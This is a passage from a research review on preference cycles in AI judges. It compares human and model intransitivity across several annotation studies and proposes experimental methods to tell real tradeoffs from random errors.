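Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes choices more transitive. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study by Tak and colleagues in which models that used more reasoning complied better with a group of rationality axioms that includes transitivity. But *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judges comparing two responses were more accurate but less transitive when they wrote out their reasoning. Xu and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning increased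 cycles.

The choices also differ between the studies. Wasson and colleagues use seven different stories in each set, and the severity ratings within a set differ by up to about one point on a five-point scale, so a model's ranking may reflect how bad the particular acts are rather than how it ranks the principles. In Chawla and colleagues' scenarios, people differ in traits such as age, profession and whether they are crossing legally. Each trait affects many pairs, so a shift in its importance can change many verdicts together.

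Neither study tests competing responses to the same prompt that are judged on helpfulness, accuracy and style. The jokes come closest, but they don't answer a shared prompt, and the researchers did not rate them on separate qualities. So we can't tell from either study how often an AI judge's cycles come from conflicts between those qualities.

### Could token probabilities replace response times?

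Response times helped psychologists separate firm preferences from close calls, and the probabilities a model assigns to its answers could serve a similar purpose. Researchers already use these probabilities to measure intransitivity. Xu and colleagues calculate a judge's win rates from them, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses them to calculate an index of transitivity in financial choices. But neither study uses them to separate tradeoffs from errors, so the following is a proposal.

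For each pair of responses, a researcher would read the log-odds that the judge favors A over B, once in each order, and average the two. Call the result the margin, m(A,B). If the judge follows a Bradley–Terry model with a fixed bonus for the first position, the bonus cancels and the margin equals the difference between the two scores. The margins around a triple must then add up to zero:

m(A,B) + m(B,C) + m(C,A) = 0

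In a cycle, all three margins have the same sign, so they can't add up to zero. The smallest margin measures how firm the cycle is. A cycle with margins of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.05 depends on a near-tie, and a slight change in the prompt could break it. If all three margins are around 2 and there is no order effect, the judge favors each winner with a probability of about 0.88. The three probabilities then add up to well over 2, so a mixture of rankings can't explain the cycle either.

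Researchers should compare the smallest margin in each cycle with the smallest margin in triples that form a ranking. If cycles nearly always contain a much closer call than rankings do, close calls are probably the main cause. If the two distributions are similar, the cycles need another explanation.

Unlike a margin, a person's response time is information separate from which option they choose. When a judge answers at once, at a temperature of 1, the probability of its answer is how often it would give that answer. Reading the probability avoids repeated sampling and the resulting sampling error, but it doesn't provide an independent check on the choices.

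The method also fails for judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tried to use the probabilities of the verdict words to detect whether a judge had seriously considered another answer. The probabilities were uninformative because the written reasoning had already determined the verdict. A researcher would instead have to sample the whole line of reasoning many times and count the verdicts.

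For those judges, reasoning length might match response time more closely. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites earlier work that found correlations of 0.34 to 0.89 between the number of reasoning tokens and people's average response times across seven kinds of task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that people took longer to answer longer items, with a correlation of 0.67, so analyses need to correct for question length. AI judges would need the same correction, because they may write more about longer responses even when the choice is easy.

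A judge can be confidently wrong, so large margins or short reasoning would not prove that a cycle reflects a real tradeoff. The word-count control suggested earlier would also help by showing how often the same judge confidently produces cycles on a question with a measurable answer.

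## Do people and models cycle on the same responses?

If people and a model produce the same cycle on the same three responses, the cycle is less likely to be an accident of sampling. It could come from a tradeoff that affects both or a mistake that both make. A cycle that only the model produces is more likely to come from a flaw in the model. Telling these explanations apart requires having people and models compare the same responses under the same conditions, but most available figures on people come from other materials or describe groups instead of individuals.

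### The human annotators in SAGE

The most direct comparison comes from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, which introduced the SAGE benchmark. The researchers had 20 graduate students judge answers to 50 of the benchmark's questions, and scored the students on the same measures as the AI judges. Each comparison took the students an average of 7.3 minutes on the easy set and 10.4 minutes on the hard set.

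The table compares the students with three models. Mismatches are pairs whose verdict changed with the presentation order. TOV is the number of changes needed to make a question's verdicts form a consistent ranking. The last column shows the TOV left on the hard set after subtracting one for each mismatch.

| Judge | Easy: mismatches | Easy: TOV | Hard: mismatches | Hard: TOV | Hard: remaining changes |
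| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 14.5% | 2.239 | 33.2% | 6.523 | 1.54 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 1.091 | 25.0% | 4.079 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 1.485 | 33.1% | 5.183 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 2.158 | 43.6% | 6.700 | 0.16 |

The SAGE researchers conclude that even qualified people struggle to keep their preferences consistent, but their study doesn't measure whether any one person was consistent. The researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different students to stop them from relying on memory. A mismatch may therefore mean only that two students disagreed. Each model, however, judged both orders itself. The models also judged all 650 questions, while the students judged only 50.

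The researchers could compare people and models more fairly without collecting new human judgments. They could take the verdicts in the two orders from different models, as they did with people, and calculate the same measures for this mixed group.

People differ most from the models in the remaining changes. On the hard set, people and Qwen3-235B had almost the same mismatch rate, but people's verdicts needed 1.54 further changes per question and Qwen3-235B's needed 0.22. None of the 13 models' verdicts needed more than 0.86. On the easy set, people's verdicts needed only 0.06.

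Random mistakes don't easily explain the 1.54. Suppose the answers have a true order and each verdict independently has a 21% chance of being wrong. The two verdicts on a pair then differ 33% of the time, as people's did. Both are wrong on 4.4% of pairs, or 0.66 pairs per question, and correcting each such pair takes two changes. The remaining changes would therefore average at most 1.3, and probably fewer, because a different ranking may fit the verdicts better than the true one. The gap between 1.3 and 1.54 could be due to chance in a sample of 50 questions or to differences in taste, and verdicts of a tie could also add to the total.

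### How consistent people can form a cyclic group

Differences in taste can produce a cycle in a group's preferences even when every annotator has a consistent ranking, a result known as the voting paradox. Suppose the annotators are split evenly among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Each of the three pairs is judged in both orders, and a randomly chosen annotator gives each of the six verdicts. Each verdict follows the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A two thirds of the time, so the cycle holds in both orders (2/3)⁶, or 8.8%, of the time.

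A simpler disagreement can also produce cycles. If half the annotators always prefer the shorter answer and half always prefer the longer one, each group verdict is equally likely to go either way. The group then has the same cycle rates as a judge that guesses, which are 25% in a single round and 3.1% for cycles that hold in both orders.

These cycles come from using different people for different pairs. They would disappear if everyone judged every pair and the majority decided, because the larger camp would win every comparison. More generally, if each person has an ideal length and ranks answers by how close they are to it, a majority vote among an odd number of people never produces a cycle. The economist Duncan Black published this result in 1948. For majority votes to form a cycle, people have to disagree about more than which point on a single scale is best.

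### Which tastes differ?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreements in two collections of human judgments about chatbot responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four annotators, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting disagreements in which nobody had more than a slight preference.

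The researchers read samples of these disagreements and labeled the likely causes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%. The table leaves out two rarer causes.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
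| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| How to refuse a request | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotator mistakes. If so, the group's combined preferences could cycle, because people who differ about length, format and the seriousness of errors don't fall along a single scale.

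But the labels are the researchers' interpretations of the pairs, and nobody asked the annotators to judge a pair again. If four people shared the same preference and each independently had a 12% chance of choosing the wrong response, they would disagree on 40% of pairs, about the same rate as in MultiPref. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other, which is better evidence for differences in taste.

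Neither collection shows whether people's preferences cycle. MultiPref has only two responses per prompt. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5, which rules cycles out.

### How often do people repeat their own choices?

People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked participants to compare two responses to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT. One response used stored information about the participant and the other didn't. Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers.

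| First answer | Same response preferred three days later |
| --- | --- |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

If every failure to repeat a choice was a reversal, people reversed themselves on 32% of comparisons. By the half rule, independent errors that produce this reversal rate would also produce cycles on 16% of triples, without any real intransitivity. A 32% reversal rate corresponds to an error rate of 20%, since 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 is 0.32. The same calculation gives about 13% for pairs with a strong preference and 21% for pairs with a slight one.

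From sampling error alone, the repeat rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, which corresponds to cycle rates between 11% and 21%. The true uncertainty is larger because the 75 comparisons came from only ten people. The difference between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance.

The predicted cycle rate of 16% is probably too high for a single sitting. Participants could answer "about the same", so some of the 24 failures to repeat a choice may not have been reversals. If half of them were changes to "about the same", people reversed 12 of the other 63 choices, or 19%, and the predicted rate falls to about 10%. Some people may also have changed their minds over the three days, which wouldn't cause cycles among choices made in one session. The rate would be lower still if errors were concentrated on close calls.

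### Cycle rates for individuals and groups

Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) directly measured how often individual people's judgments of search results are transitive. In *Here or There*, six Microsoft employees chose the more relevant web page from each of a series of pairs, across 51 search queries. On average, more than 99% of triples were transitive, and no assessor fell below 98%.

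Cycles may be even rarer than that implies. The researchers counted how often an assessor who preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. A ranking of A, B and C contains one such chain and a cycle contains three, so if they counted every chain, a 1% failure rate means that only about 0.3% of triples are cycles.

The assessors agreed with one another much less than they agreed with themselves. When one assessor preferred one page of a pair, another preferred the other page about 21% of the time. If independent mistakes caused those disagreements, the half rule predicts cycles on about 10% of each assessor's triples, whether the mistakes were random or repeated. The actual rate was much lower, which suggests that the assessors mostly followed different but consistent rankings. This is better evidence for differences in taste than the labels in *Diverging Preferences*, although it concerns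 web pages rather than chatbot responses.

The way the pages appeared may have made the assessors look more consistent than they were. The preferred page stayed on screen for the next comparison, so a cycle would often have required the current winner to lose to a page that an earlier winner had beaten. Assessors could also remove a page from later comparisons by marking it as bad. The task was also much easier than judging answers for SAGE, with a median of about three seconds per choice.

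Groups of people produced more cycles. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2021) collected judgments from online workers on 12 search queries with 12 documents each. At least three workers judged each pair, and a weighted majority vote determined the group's preference. On average, 4% of triples formed cycles, ranging from 0% to 9% across queries. Each worker judged only a small share of the pairs, so the researchers had too few triples from any one person to analyze.

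When workers could call two documents equivalent, 25% of triples violated transitivity. Amidei (2020) suggests in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* that the difference from judgments without ties may reflect chance, because random answers violate transitivity about twice as often when ties are allowed. But chance explains only part of the difference. On Amidei's scale, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect consistency, the results score 0.84 without ties and 0.52 with them. Most of the violations involved at least two ties.

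The group rate was similar for written arguments. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019) found cycles in 3.8% of 892 triples, with about 16 people judging each pair. But the selection of pairs removed many likely causes of cycles. The arguments in each pair were similar in length, so people had little reason to disagree about length, and their separate quality scores differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so there were fewer close calls. The study also asked annotators which argument most people would prefer, rather than which one they preferred themselves.

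Gupta and Kumar's AI judges had average rates of 0.8% to 4.1% when comparing the coherence of summaries, in the same range as these human results. But the judges compared different texts by a different criterion, and a single model's cycles are not equivalent to a group's.

### Human labels that cannot form a cycle

Some studies of AI judges compare them with human data that cannot contain a cycle, because each item has a single score. In Gupta and Kumar's study, for example, each summary had a human rating from 1 to 5, averaged over three people.

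*LFQA-HP-1M* has 1.3 million human preferences but doesn't report a human cycle rate to compare with its judges' cycle rates of 4.7%, 12.2% and 15.3%. Many of the preferences come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the dataset counts a comment as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier one. About 70% of the sample used to test how well the judges matched people came from these sites.

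The dataset shows that a judge's cycle rate can be a poor guide to its agreement with people. GPT-4o matched the human preference on 69.4% of pairs, Llama-4 on 68.4% and Gemini-2.5 on 68.3%. Gemini had more than three times GPT-4o's cycle rate but agreed with people only about one percentage point less often.

Studies of moral judgment compare people and models on more similar material. A human study by Regenwetter and others found that people's moral choices were transitive. Wasson and colleagues based their test of five language models on that study and found that the models' choices often weren't. This difference may come from pooling, because the human study pooled choices across different stories, and pooling made most of the models look transitive too. Their pooled rankings also resembled those of most people, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad.

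A shortage of suitable data has held back research on this question. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* noted in March 2025 that there was no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences, and gave this as a reason to treat transitivity as a sign of a capable judge. This default is reasonable, but it counts every cycle against the judge, including any that people share.

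### The same triples, in the same direction

People and a model could have equal cycle rates for different reasons, because random and repeated mistakes produce cycles equally often. If a person makes random mistakes on 20% of comparisons and a model always misjudges the same 20% of pairs, both have cycles on 16% of triples, but only the model's cycles would stay the same from one session to the next. Pokharel and colleagues recommend measuring variation between runs as well.

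Agreement on separate pairs also doesn't show whether people and models share cycles. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56.0% of the time, while a model agreed with the human majority 72.0% of the time. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a model that ranks them A, B, C has no cycle but still agrees with the person on two of the three pairs, or 67%.

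A better test is whether a person and a model form cycles on the same triples and in the same direction. Suppose the person has cycles on 16% of triples and the model on 5%. If their cycles are unrelated, we would expect both to have a cycle on 0.8% of triples. Half of those cycles would match in direction by chance, so we would expect matching cycles on 0.4% of triples.

More overlap than this wouldn't establish a shared tradeoff, because close calls also create overlap. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 triples are three-way ties on which the person and the model both choose at random. The model cycles on about 50 of those triples and no others, while the person cycles on about 50 of them and 110 others. Both then cycle on 12 or 13 of the same triples, instead of the 8 expected if their cycles were unrelated. Only about half of these shared cycles run in the same direction, so checking direction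 would help identify overlap that comes from close calls.

But random mistakes can also make the directions match. Suppose the person and the model share a ranking, and each has a constant error rate that doesn't depend on how close the responses are. The cycle that needs one mistake is then more common than the opposite cycle, which needs two. With cycle rates of 16% and 5%, the directions would match on about 77% of the triples where both have a cycle. Researchers therefore need to know whether the cycles recur when people and models judge the same pairs again.

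The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Do the cycles return? | Overlap between person and model | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choices on near-ties | Rarely | More than unrelated cycles | Evenly split |
| Random mistakes around a shared ranking | Rarely | About the same as unrelated cycles | Mostly the same |
| The same repeated mistakes | Usually | More than unrelated cycles | The same |
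| A tradeoff handled by the same rule | Usually | More than unrelated cycles | The same |
| A tradeoff handled by different rules | Usually | May be more than unrelated cycles | Can be opposite |

The predictions in the third and fourth rows are the same, so repeated judgments can't distinguish a shared mistake from a shared tradeoff. For example, a person and a model might both overlook a false claim in a fluent answer and notice it only when the other answer contradicts it. A model trained on human preferences could have learned that mistake from people. Telling a mistake from a tradeoff requires information about the responses themselves.

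### How to run the comparison

With only 4 matching triples expected per 1,000 by chance, researchers would need a very large random sample. It would take less work to start by having the model judge many triples, with repeated queries in both orders, and selecting 100 that form stable cycles. They would also need 100 comparison triples on which the model's choices are equally close but form a ranking. They would then need to confirm the selected cycles with new queries, because selecting for cycles favors triples that looked cyclic by luck. As with Tversky's screened participants, the results couldn't show how common cycles are in general.

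Each person should judge all three pairs in a triple, in both orders, and repeat them in a later session, for a total of 12 verdicts per triple. Comparisons from other prompts should come in between, so that people can't easily remember their choices. The model should get the same instructions and options as people, including a tie if people can choose one.

Two sessions are enough to rule out most accidental cycles, even if people are as unreliable as the ten participants who repeated their choices after three days. With one verdict per pair in each session and an assumed error rate of 20%, someone with a consistent ranking would produce a given cycle in both sessions at most 1.6% of the time. Someone choosing at random would also do so 1.6% of the time, and a person who really has that cycle would do so 26% of the time. Over the 100 triples on which the model has a cycle, people should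 repeat the model's cycle in both sessions on one or two triples if they share none of its cycles, about 8 if they share a quarter of them, and about 26 if they share them all.

The main obstacle is the amount of human work. SAGE's annotators needed 10.4 minutes per comparison on hard questions. At that rate, the 12 verdicts for one triple take about two hours, and 200 triples take 416 hours if one person judges each triple. Shorter responses would reduce the time. So would having one person compare six responses to the same prompt, which gives 20 triples from only 15 pairs. Those triples share pairs, however, so a single mistake could create several cycles.

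At least two people should judge each triple separately. This doubles the work but shows how often people share the same cycles. Otherwise, a low overlap between people and the model would be hard to interpret, because people might not share cycles with each other either. *STATe-of-Thoughts* ran a similar check on single pairs, removing one person at a time and comparing both that person and the model with everyone else. In 84.1% of comparisons, the model agreed with the remaining people at least as often as the removed person did. Researchers could do the same with cycles, as long as they compare individuals instead of combining people's verdicts into a majority.

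After the last comparison, each person should rate the responses separately for helpfulness, accuracy and style. Asking for ratings earlier could change their choices. In Pogrebna and Butler's experiment, cycles became less common after people ranked the gambles. Experts should also check the responses for factual errors.

The ratings would then help separate tradeoffs from mistakes. Counting wins and going by the largest difference often predict cycles in opposite directions, so researchers could fit a rule to some triples and test whether it predicts the direction of cycles on others. If it works for both people and the model, and the cycles remain after experts point out any errors, a shared tradeoff is the most likely explanation. If the cycles instead disappear once people learn about an error, they came from a shared mistake.
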